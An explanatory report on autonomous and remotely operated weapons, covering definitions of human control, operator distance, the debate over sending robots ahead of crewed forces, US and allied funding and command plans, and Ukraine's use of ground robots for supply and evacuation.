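# Sending Autonomous Systems Ahead of Crewed Forces, and What Operator Distance Does to Human Control

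## Crewed, remote and autonomous weapons: the basic terms

Uncrewed weapons are aircraft, ground vehicles and boats that fight with nobody aboard. A person steers most of them through a camera from somewhere safer. Some fly or drive themselves for part of the way, and a few can find and attack a target with no further human help. Uncrewed weapons are now ordinary equipment. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts drones' share of strike missions in Ukraine at roughly 80 percent on both sides.

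Armed forces face two connected choices: whether to send machines against the enemy ahead of crewed vehicles, aircraft, ships and soldiers, and how far back to place the people who direct those machines. The second choice raises the question of how distance affects those people's control over killing. Imprecise terms confuse much of the debate about both choices, because people use "drone" or "autonomous" for a machine that a pilot continuously flies by hand and also for one that nobody can call back.

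### One vehicle, five ways to run it

Picture an armoured vehicle crossing a field toward a line of trees, where enemy infantry wait with anti-tank missiles.

A crewed platform is any vehicle, aircraft or vessel with people aboard. In a vehicle with a driver, a gunner and a commander, for example, the gunner sees movement, the commander gives the order, and the gunner fires. Anything that hits the vehicle may also hit the crew.

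A vehicle without a crew is an uncrewed system, a term that means only that nobody is aboard. Uncrewed land vehicles are usually called ground robots, and armies use them for supply, evacuation and mine-laying as well as combat. If a person elsewhere steers the vehicle continuously, it is a remotely operated system. This operator might sit in a cellar five kilometres back with a screen and a hand controller, and does all the driving, looking, aiming and firing that a crew would do. The operator does this over the link, which is a radio, fibre-optic or satellite connection. The FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft often used as a one-way weapon, is operated the same way.

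The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive whose terms are used well beyond the Pentagon, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. For example, a vehicle drives itself across a field, and its cameras mark four warm shapes among the trees. The operator picks one, and the turret tracks it and fires. The software may find candidates, rank them and even time the shot, but it may not add a target of its own. A selected group must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, rather than "enemy tanks" in general. The category also includes terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen.

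With a different setting, the vehicle chooses among the four shapes and fires while the operator watches and can halt it. This makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The vehicle could also go into the trees with no one watching. Both versions, even the supervised one, are autonomous weapon systems under the directive, which defines these as weapons that can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

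Such a vehicle fires at anything that matches a stored description, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, calls a "target profile". The profile can be a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon can use crude technology. Mines qualify, and so do some of the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. A vehicle that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that someone set beforehand, does not qualify.

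The same weapon can move between these categories. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator supervising, and the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Diplomats have leaned toward classifying weapons by capability. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons told delegates that their working description depended on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, the Altius could count as autonomous even when a person approves every strike. To work out who decided on a given strike, though, it is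 more useful to know which mode the weapon was in at the time.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches and can stop an attack. When people are out of the loop, no one can step in after the weapon is activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category, "on the loop" to the supervised category and "out of the loop" to the fully autonomous category.

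The shorthand is useful, but it doesn't specify which parts of an attack the person controls. The same briefing counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, so the person who launches one is in the loop even if they cannot call it back. A supervisor on the loop can stop an attack that they did not choose.

"In the loop" can also describe people who give very different amounts of thought to an attack. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) uses a five-level scale. At the top level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a person chooses one. At the third, the program chooses and a person must approve. At the fourth, the program chooses and a person has a limited time to veto. At the bottom level, the program attacks without human involvement. A soldier who has studied the treeline for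 ten minutes and a soldier who taps "yes" on a target box drawn by software are both in the loop, but the second is much more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### First contact

First contact is the moment when opposing forces first meet and one side's position is discovered or comes under fire. At the treeline, that will probably be the vehicle's position, because the vehicle has to move and its noise, dust and heat give it away, while the missile team can lie still under a net.

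The side that sees the other first chooses the moment, range and weapon. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cross a kilometre of open ground, while a missile flying at 200 metres a second covers two kilometres in ten seconds. The missile team therefore has minutes to wait for a good shot, but the vehicle's crew has only about ten seconds to notice the launch, locate its source and respond.

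The side that shows itself first does not always lose. Thick armour may survive the first hit, and a commander may expose a vehicle on purpose, with artillery ready to strike back, because a missile team gives away its position when it fires. Much of the appeal of sending an uncrewed vehicle ahead, as a 2016 proposal for a robotic vanguard recommended, is that it can draw the enemy's first shot without putting a crew at risk. Drones have also made first contact happen earlier. In Ukraine, they can find and strike almost anything that moves in the kill zone, a belt on both sides of the front line. A vehicle there may make first contact long before its crew can see any trees that might hide a missile team.

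### Three things "distance" can mean

Operator distance, in its plain sense, is the number of kilometres between operator and target. People who worry about distant operators often mean the weapon's dependence on its communications link, or how much of its behaviour fails when the connection is lost. Bondar and Mande call this link a tether and write that when jamming, terrain or the curve of the Earth cuts it, most of today's machines fall out of the sky or drift off course. Distance can also mean the gap between the last human decision and the strike. This gap includes both the time that passes, which may be seconds or hours, and the choices the machine makes in that time, such as where to search, which object to attack and when to dive.

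In a Ukrainian demonstration in April 2026, according to the manufacturer Wild Hornets, an operator steered one of its interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones, from 2,000 kilometres away. Reports disagree about where the operator and the drone were. Moroziuk's *'Incredible record'*, a news story for the Kyiv Independent, placed the operator in northern Ukraine and noted that the company had not disclosed the target, the date or the country in which the drone flew. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian pilots now down Shaheds thousands of kilometers away* (2026) placed the drone in northern Ukraine and the operator abroad. The second version seems likelier, because The Defense Post quotes a Ukrainian lawmaker, Marian Zablotskiy, who says that he was the pilot and that he flew the drone from outside the country.

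None of these reports describes a hit on that flight. The longest-range kills reported in any detail are those of two Russian drones, which a soldier shot down from about 500 kilometres away with the same system. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claiming that targets were downed at "hundreds and thousands of kilometres", but he gave no place or date.

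Suppose a pilot steers an interceptor all the way to impact from 2,000 kilometres away. Both the distance and the dependence on the communications link are extreme. In an earlier remote interception, covered in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Litavr just intercepted Shahed in way nobody had before* (2026), the system needed an internet connection at both the control centre and the launch site. In the 2,000-kilometre case, the pilot still makes choices until the last instant, so almost no time passes between decision and strike, and the software picks no targets.

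An imaginary soldier two kilometres from the treeline, by contrast, launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. This one selects its own target. It needs no link to an operator, so jamming that link has no effect. The soldier is a thousand times closer than the pilot and may well hear the explosion. But at launch the soldier does not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, or when, and the machine may go on making choices for twenty minutes. This lack of knowledge is the ICRC's concern about autonomous weapons, and a shorter range does not reduce it.

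Real operations often fall between remote control and autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the signal. Engineers often make a weapon less dependent on its link by giving its software more tasks, and each added task means the weapon does a little more after the last human decision.

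### Four parts of human control

Human control here means a person's ability to understand, decide on, stop and answer for a use of force. No official text uses this exact wording, though several come close. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Eklund (2020) compared the definitions that states and campaigners had proposed. Recurring elements were understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability. Eklund also found that the parties disagreed about what these require in practice, such as whether an operator must always be able to cancel an attack, and concluded that the concept was still too vague to base regulation on. The Pentagon's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is even vaguer.

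Knowledge of the situation comes first because the rest depends on it. A thermal camera may show the operator four warm shapes in the trees without showing that one of them is wounded or trying to surrender. Sharkey's highest level of control requires the operator to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, including any changes since it was planned.

The person must also make a real decision, which requires grounds for saying yes or no, time to weigh them, and the practical freedom to refuse. Someone who approves every target the software marks, as fast as it marks them, has little control over the outcome.

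A supervisor's ability to stop an attack depends partly on equipment. The ICRC's 2019 paper *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists awareness of the situation, enough time, and some mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link, as requirements for a supervisor. An operator who has awareness and time but loses the link can no longer stop the attack, and may not be able to see it either.

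Responsibility afterwards means that an identifiable person answers for the result. In the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, governments provisionally agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a later United Nations transcript. The provisional agreement on accountability still leaves open which person is responsible. The commander orders the use of a weapon, the operator steers or supervises it, and a launch crew may do neither. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single FPV strike, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Remote piloting spreads these people farther apart. UNITED24 Media reports that ground teams still have to assemble, position and prepare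 the new Ukrainian interceptors, while the pilot may be in another city.

### From target drones to today's mix

The first uncrewed aircraft in regular military service were practice targets for gunners. Britain flew the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane, in the 1930s, and the US Navy soon had its own targets, which it called drones. During the Vietnam War, the United States sent jet-powered aircraft developed from its target drones to photograph places too dangerous for pilots.

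The United States used the Predator, a slow propeller aircraft, for surveillance in the 1990s and began firing missiles from it at targets in Afghanistan in 2001. In what became the standard arrangement, a crew near the runway handled take-off and landing, and a crew in Nevada flew the mission by satellite. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, pointed out that pilots flew the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, with stick and rudder, sometimes from the other side of the globe. He contrasted these aircraft with the Global Hawk, a largely automated surveillance aircraft whose operator directs it with a keyboard and mouse. He also objected to the word "unmanned" because it suggests that no person is involved.

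Weapons that choose their own targets existed before the Predator. Mines are far older, and from the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, a drone that could detect and attack enemy radars by itself. Later cases are less clear. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone hunting retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts therefore called the drone fully autonomous, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

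Most drones flying over Ukraine are remotely operated, though Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine. The evidence for fully autonomous attacks is less clear. The usual example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single drone, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security says only that the V2U can "reportedly" do this, and neither source describes a particular strike in which it did.

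## Should machines or crews go first? The two main views

Military planners disagree about whether machines or crews should make first contact with the enemy. Some want uncrewed systems to go ahead, with soldiers and crewed platforms following once the enemy has shown itself. Others expect crewed forces to stay at or near the front and use machines as one weapon among several. Few hold either view strictly. The generals who want robots in front also plan to send infantry in behind them, and most of the sceptics are willing to buy more drones. The two sides differ over how much of the work at the front still needs a person there, and how soon that will change.

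### The case for machines first

In March 2016 Robert Sadowski, then the US Army's chief roboticist, told a conference in Virginia that the Army should think about a "robotic vanguard" for its manoeuvre formations, the units that advance to close with an enemy. Vergun (2016) reported in *Robots*, an Army news story, that Sadowski saw no reason to put people in the platform that makes first contact, because it runs the greatest risk. Sadowski wanted the robot to be a "bullet catcher" and expected it to reveal where the enemy was firing from.

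The argument for sending machines first rests on three claims: people are costly and vulnerable, first contact is the most dangerous moment, and machines are replaceable.

One drawback of using crews is that their own side will go to great lengths to get them back, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has nobody to rescue. In early April 2026 an Iranian missile brought down an American F-15E strike fighter with a crew of two. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel took part in the search and rescue. Slayton (2026) reports in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue* that almost 100 troops went into Iran. Special forces brought out the wounded second airman, according to Stewart and Alaa El-Din (2026) in *US special forces rescue second F-15 airman from Iran*.

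This is an extreme case, because the crew came down inside a hostile country. *US F-16 goes down near Iran, pilot rescued by drone boat* (Simkins, 2026) relays a report of a much smaller recovery near the Strait of Hormuz in December. Machines can apparently reduce the effort of rescuing crews, as well as replace them.

Crews also make equipment expensive. *Empowering the Edge*, by retired generals Hinote (US Air Force) and Ryan (Australian Army), describes how Western armed forces add layers of protection to aircraft, tanks and ships to keep the people inside alive. Each new layer costs more and protects less, until the equipment is so valuable that commanders hesitate to use it. Opponents have spent two decades developing cheaper weapons to find and destroy it. Uncrewed systems shift the cost problem to the defender. A defender facing a wave of cheap drones must either fire expensive missiles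 at them, knowing that more waves are coming, or accept the damage.

The claim about first contact holds best where an attacker has to come through a particular place. The standard example is breaching, in which engineers clear a lane through mines, wire and earth barriers under fire from defenders who know where the lane must be. Using a machine for this job spares the engineers the worst of the risk.

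In a deep kill zone like Ukraine's, the danger is more spread out. Drones strike supply vehicles, stretcher parties and soldiers walking to their positions, many of them well behind the leading troops. A robot in front does little to protect them. Defenders who recognise the robot as a cheap machine may also let it pass and wait for the infantry, unless it is dangerous enough that they have to stop it.

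Making a ground combat robot cheap enough to replace is harder than it sounds. Gen. James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, which planned the Army's future equipment, said in March 2025 that a machine for ground combat should be either "expensive and exquisite" or "cheap and mass". According to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers*, he wanted to avoid spending most of the money on the 80 percent of systems in between. But a robot that leads tanks has to keep up with them across country, carry good sensors and probably a gun, and survive long enough to be useful, which pushes its price toward the middle.

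Replacing machines also depends on factories. Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, report that Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million drones in one year and might make seven million the next. They put American assembly at 300,000 to 400,000 a year. An army that cannot replace its machines quickly will start to protect them, as it came to protect its crewed platforms.

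None of these claims requires a machine that chooses its own targets. In Sadowski's example, if the Army replaces 16 truck drivers with 16 self-driving trucks, the convoy loses the drivers' 16 rifles. He suggested arming the trucks and making a soldier the "remote triggerman", who would decide when to shoot while the software drove.

Bondar and Mande go further. They want to send robots to the front and pull people back in two stages, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a role "on the loop", where they supervise the robots without approving each action. The wish to spare lives justifies the first stage, but someone could accept everything Sadowski said about risk and still want a person to approve every shot. The second stage therefore needs other reasons, mainly that jamming cuts the links to operators and that remotely operated drones take too many people to run. Petraeus,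 a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Flanagan add that speed matters, because they expect the side that waits for human approval to lose.

### From a proposal to US Army tests

Armed ground robots were an old idea by 2016. Sadowski told his audience that in the 1950s the Army built a remotely operated vehicle called Little David, with a television camera, a machine gun and a flamethrower. It struggled off the road, which was still the main difficulty sixty years later. In 2014 seven military vehicles had driven themselves in convoy at more than 40 miles an hour, but the Army was still testing its vehicles on roads, and soldiers mostly fight away from roads.

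In 2025, Rainey gave the idea of sending machines first the slogan "no blood through first contact". He offered modest examples, such as sending a robot to clear a building or lay a line charge, a string of explosives that blasts a path through an obstacle. He did not expect robots to replace soldiers everywhere, and wanted them to leave people more room to solve problems and make "values-based" decisions.

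The same month, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army planned to field its first "human-machine integrated formation" platoons by 2027, with one version for armoured units and another for infantry. Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, an officer on the programme, said the Army wanted machines to make first contact in place of soldiers and to push its forward line of robots out as far as possible. He also wanted to minimise the mental load on the soldiers, which is a practical limit on the scheme because an infantryman cannot watch the field while he is watching a robot's camera.

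By February 2026 the Army was testing robots and drones in the 82nd Airborne, 25th Infantry and 4th Infantry Divisions and the 36th Engineer Brigade. The Washington Times (2026) described one demonstration in an AI-assisted summary of its interview with Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer. While a small drone laid smoke to hide the work, an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 vehicle towed a mine-clearing charge into place and fired it autonomously, without exposing any soldiers to the blast.

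The demonstration fits the argument well, but it was a test against an obstacle, with no enemy trying to stop the machine, and the official who described it is responsible for the programme. Deciding when to blow up a minefield is also morally easier than deciding whom to shoot. According to Miller, the Army's other priorities are resupplying troops under attack and evacuating the wounded. Ukrainian units already use ground robots for both.

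### American money and a new command

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. The total request for drones and defences against them was $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

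According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. All of it was for research and development. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, a Pentagon budget official, said such money can buy some equipment, but not usually in large lots. Even the full sum would therefore not have bought a finished robotic force to send ahead of crews.

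Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that in June senior senators were already doubtful about another reconciliation bill. If the money did not come, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. This would have forced a direct choice between crewed and uncrewed forces.

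Senators have not made that choice. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a bill that had not become law by early December, would give DAWG an additional $3 billion, less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon had hoped to get through reconciliation. It would also add about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s, which are crewed fighters. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued that one-time funding cannot build autonomous forces by itself.

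Plans for a command to run the machines have grown faster than the funding. U.S. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean, set up its own command on 21 April 2026, according to its *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Eight days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. The law blog Inside Government Contracts described a sub-unified command as a permanent organisation, drawn from several services, that reports to one of the eleven combatant commands through which the United States runs its operations.

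A Senate committee went further in its June defence bill, which would have created a full combatant command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of robots. He said that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In October, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up a component of the command.

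The command is still being built. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable that a planning team called Project Agincourt issued on 30 November. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Their mission statement covers building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and winning "the cost exchange", but leaves open whether those systems should go ahead of soldiers or fight beside them.

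### British and Chinese plans

Britain has been more specific about the mix. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set the Army a "20-40-40" formula: 20 percent crewed platforms, 40 percent reusable uncrewed systems, and 40 percent consumables such as shells, missiles and one-way drones. The crewed platforms would control the rest. Crews would become a minority of the force and would still travel with it, but perhaps not at its head. The formula therefore partly satisfies both camps. It is a target, however, and does not specify how far behind the machines the crews should be.

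China has published less detail about whether machines or crews would go first. Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress in 2022 called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and in September 2025 the army showed uncrewed ground vehicles, aircraft and underwater craft at a parade in Beijing. This is good evidence that China is investing in every kind of uncrewed system, but the parade reveals little about how China would use them in combat or how autonomous they would be.

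### The case for keeping crews at or near the front

In *UAS not RMA*, Mandle (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, argues that unmanned aerial systems (UAS), or drones, are not a revolution in military affairs (RMA) because they have improved existing ways of fighting without replacing them. He compares drones with the longbow and the repeating rifle, which also put more distance between a fighter and a target. On this view, armies still need people to defend territory, deal with the population and keep order after the fighting, because controlling the air over a town does not give an army control of the town itself.

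Mandle's strongest evidence is that Ukraine and Russia were both critically short of soldiers despite their enormous stocks of drones. If machines could do the infantry's work, the shortage should have mattered less. Supporters of machines-first fairly reply that a shortage of soldiers is an excellent reason to use robots, and that Ukraine's might have been fatal without them. The shortage shows that drones had not replaced infantry, but not how many more soldiers each side would have needed without drones.

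He also cites reports that FPV drones destroyed only 10 to 15 percent of the armoured vehicles lost in Ukraine, and that most FPV strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped. These reports are compatible with Bondar and Mande's figure of 80 percent, which measures strike missions, because drones can fly most of the missions and finish off vehicles that other weapons have crippled. The War College posted the essay in August 2026, but Mandle treats peace talks in 2025 as still to come, so his figures describe an earlier stage of the war.

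Antonio Calcara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They studied the wars in Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh and found a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces to be effective. They rejected the idea that drones had eliminated close combat. Their cases came before Ukraine's mass use of small, cheap FPV drones. Their point about support has held up better than their point about vulnerability, because a commander with enough of these drones can accept losing thousands.

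Adaptability is another reason to keep people forward. Scharre argued in 2015 that machines beat people at fast, precise or repetitive tasks but fail badly outside the conditions they were built for, while people cope with surprises. So he wanted mixed forces, which he compared to teams of human and computer chess players, then stronger than either alone. He made an exception for major advances in computing methods such as neural networks. Those advances have since happened, so the argument now needs testing on current machines in mud, smoke and confusion.

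Scharre's point about communications has held up better. He expected people to remain forward in the battlespace, particularly to command when long-range links degrade. A person a few kilometres from the robots can use shorter links, run a cable, or go and look. Greater autonomy would also reduce the need for a link, but many people want to avoid that. The argument is a reason to keep a commander near the front, but it does not require crews to go first. The commander could stay in an armoured vehicle behind a ridge while a robot crosses it.

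Uncrewed forces also need a lot of people. When the US Air Force expanded its Predator fleet, each aircraft required a support structure of about 150 people, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), a summary of an opinion piece by Petraeus and Flanagan. Aircraft were easier to find than the crews, mechanics and analysts to run them. This counts against the idea that an army can make up for a shortage of soldiers just by buying robots, but not against the argument that robots spare lives, since most of the people supporting the aircraft were far from danger.

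Petraeus and Flanagan expect whole formations of autonomous machines, so they are hardly sceptics, but they object to the order in which the Pentagon is doing things. They calculate that less than 2 percent of the planned spending on autonomous warfare would go to doctrine and integration, which means deciding how units will use the machines and fit them in with everything else. They want Congress to reserve at least 5 percent for doctrine, training and force design. On a budget of $54.6 billion, that would be about $2.7 billion.

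They also point out that the US services have no shared framework for commanding autonomous formations at scale and are not yet training officers to turn a commander's intentions into instructions a machine can follow. If people supervise machines from further back, more of their control will consist of such instructions. An army that sends robots first without this training keeps its soldiers out of first contact with the enemy, but its commanders may not understand what they have instructed the robots to do.

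### Does sparing soldiers make force easier to choose?

One objection is that although machines save soldiers' lives, they may make leaders more willing to use force. The prospect of casualties restrains governments. A leader may order a raid by machines that would have been unthinkable with soldiers aboard, and the other side may respond by killing people. Scharre similarly warned that advantages in robotics can create a seductive illusion of quick, easy wars. He doubted that the advantage would last, since opponents get the same weapons, and he expected wars to keep causing real human losses before they end.

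Hinote and Ryan consider the same restraint a problem. They argue that when a country cannot accept losing its crewed forces, opponents doubt that it will use them, so its threats deter less. Both sides agree that uncrewed forces make leaders more willing to act. Whether that is good depends on which actions they would otherwise have avoided, since concern about casualties may make leaders hesitate both to defend an ally and to start a foolish war.

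It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody can tell which attacks leaders would have rejected if a pilot had been at risk. Responses to a loss are easier to study. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals play experimental wargames about a crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. In one version the aircraft had a crew, and in the other it was a drone. Teams that lost a drone generally chose more restrained responses than teams that lost a crewed aircraft.

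A real case from June 2019 is consistent with this. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The F-15E loss of 2026 is a rough contrast, because it led the United States to send troops into Iran who would otherwise have had no reason to be there. The two countries were already fighting, however, so it does not show whether losing a crewed aircraft starts a war.

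Lin-Greenberg's results answer only part of the objection. They concern how a state reacts when it loses a drone, whereas the objection is mainly about why it sent the drone. Leaders might use machines to start more confrontations, and fewer of those confrontations might escalate. The players in his games also knew that nobody would die. And the restraint he found was on the side that lost the machine. If a robotic vanguard kills thirty soldiers, their government still has to respond to those deaths, even if it destroyed many robots.

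### What would show which view is right

The two views make different measurable predictions, most clearly about who is present when ground changes hands. If machines can lead, uncrewed systems should capture some positions alone, and their side should hold those positions for weeks without sending in infantry. If Mandle is right, soldiers will arrive soon after every lasting gain, whatever went in first. Videos of robots capturing a trench cannot settle this without a record of who was there a week later.

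Casualty records could test the claim about first contact if they separated soldiers killed in an advance from those killed while carrying supplies, changing positions or operating drones. A vanguard that works should reduce total deaths for a comparable operation. If it only shifts deaths from the leading vehicle to the supply road, the army has made first contact safer without reducing deaths overall. It would also help to know whether defenders fire at the robots or wait for the people behind them.

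The two camps also differ on staffing. The machines-first argument, at least for those who expect autonomy, depends on the number of people per working machine falling, counting mechanics, launch crews and analysts as well as operators. The other camp expects machines to keep requiring many people. Researchers can test both positions against unit rosters.

What happens when the link fails also matters. If most machines can finish useful missions under jamming with nobody nearby, the case for forward commanders gets weaker. If units keep moving people closer to restore contact, Scharre's expectation holds. Records should include what the machine did on its own after losing the link, because driving home and continuing to choose targets could both be counted as handling the loss.

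Finally, an army that adds drones to a full set of tanks and fighters could hold either view. If it stopped buying crewed platforms, or retired them, because machines had taken over their job at the front, that would be much stronger evidence that it favors sending machines first. The senators who voted for 25 more F-35s evidently don't think it is time to do that.

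## Ground robots in Ukraine: who goes first in practice

The war in Ukraine has produced the most evidence on ground robots in combat, so it is the best place to test both views. Ukrainian ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026, nearly all of them supply and evacuation runs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a higher total for each month after that, up to 25,143 in August. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 missions in October, which is about one every 85 seconds.

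These figures come from the Ukrainian Defence Ministry and include only successful missions, so they leave out a robot that hits a mine on the way. Units log each success in Delta, the military's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment, which gives them good reason to log every one. The figures show how quickly the use of robots has grown, but not how often a robot completes its mission.

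### Carrying supplies and wounded soldiers

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation and about 2 percent are combat. The combat share across the whole army may be even lower, because the brigade has a dedicated ground-robot battalion and a particular interest in armed robots.

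Drones have made this work necessary. Trucks can bring supplies only as far as distribution points in the rear. From there, pickups, then all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally soldiers on foot have traditionally carried them forward. Much of that route now lies in the kill zone, which reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026, according to *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Bidochko cites cases of soldiers having to walk up to 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. It also reports that robots now evacuate all its dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield.

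On a typical supply run, the robot brings water and batteries to soldiers who are already holding the position and who stay there after it leaves. It makes a dangerous journey in place of people, but it doesn't lead them to the position.

The missions still support part of the case for sending machines first. In a kill zone, whatever moves is likely to make first contact, and on many supply routes that is now a robot. Robots in Ukraine have probably saved the most lives so far on supply routes behind the attack, rather than at the head of it, as advocates of a robotic vanguard expected.

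Evacuation by ground robot can be slow and risky for the casualty. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle and sent a Bizon ground robot to fetch a wounded soldier. The robot covered about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours, slower than walking. It was hit by an FPV drone and lost its link for a while, but the soldier survived.

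### Seven robots for one soldier

Another Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Ukrainian forces lost six ground robots trying to rescue him before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. Bidochko, who cites a Ukrainian military news service for the story, thinks losing six robots to save him was justifiable compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground.

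Small Wars Journal puts the price of one armed Ukrainian robot at $10,000 to $30,000. If the six robots lost in the rescue were priced similarly, they cost $60,000 to $180,000 in total.

The robots saved one life, and perhaps the lives of a first rescue party. Even if stretcher parties of four had run the same risk as the robots, and every failure had killed the whole party, the six failures would not have cost 24 lives, because no sane commander would send a fifth party after losing four. The commander would more likely have given up after losing the first, or never sent one, and left the man to hide or try to walk out.

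Sending four people to rescue one soldier stops making sense once each rescuer's chance of dying exceeds one in four, because even a party certain to get the soldier out would then lose more than one life on average. Six of the seven robots failed, a loss rate of 86 percent. If people had faced only a third of that risk, about 29 percent, a party of four would still have expected to lose slightly more than one member. Bidochko's conclusion therefore holds even on fairly generous assumptions about how much better people would have done.

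It still depends on several things we can't know from the story. People can hear a drone, lie still, or climb out of a crater that would trap a robot, so their risk may have been far lower than a third. Seven trips are also a tiny sample, and the operators may have learned the route from their failures. The soldier could wait, but a man bleeding heavily would have died long before the seventh robot arrived. The six lost robots could also have carried ammunition or water to other positions, where soldiers also die from shortages. Selection is also a problem, because a unit that lost six robots and gave up would be unlikely to publicise it.

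### What happens when the robots don't arrive

Russia also uses ground robots to supply its forward troops, and Ukraine attacks them with drones. In September, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) that drones had hit more than 3,000 since January, including over 500 destroyed or knocked out in August. By late November, Ukraine was claiming more than 4,000 hits and said the losses were forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026).

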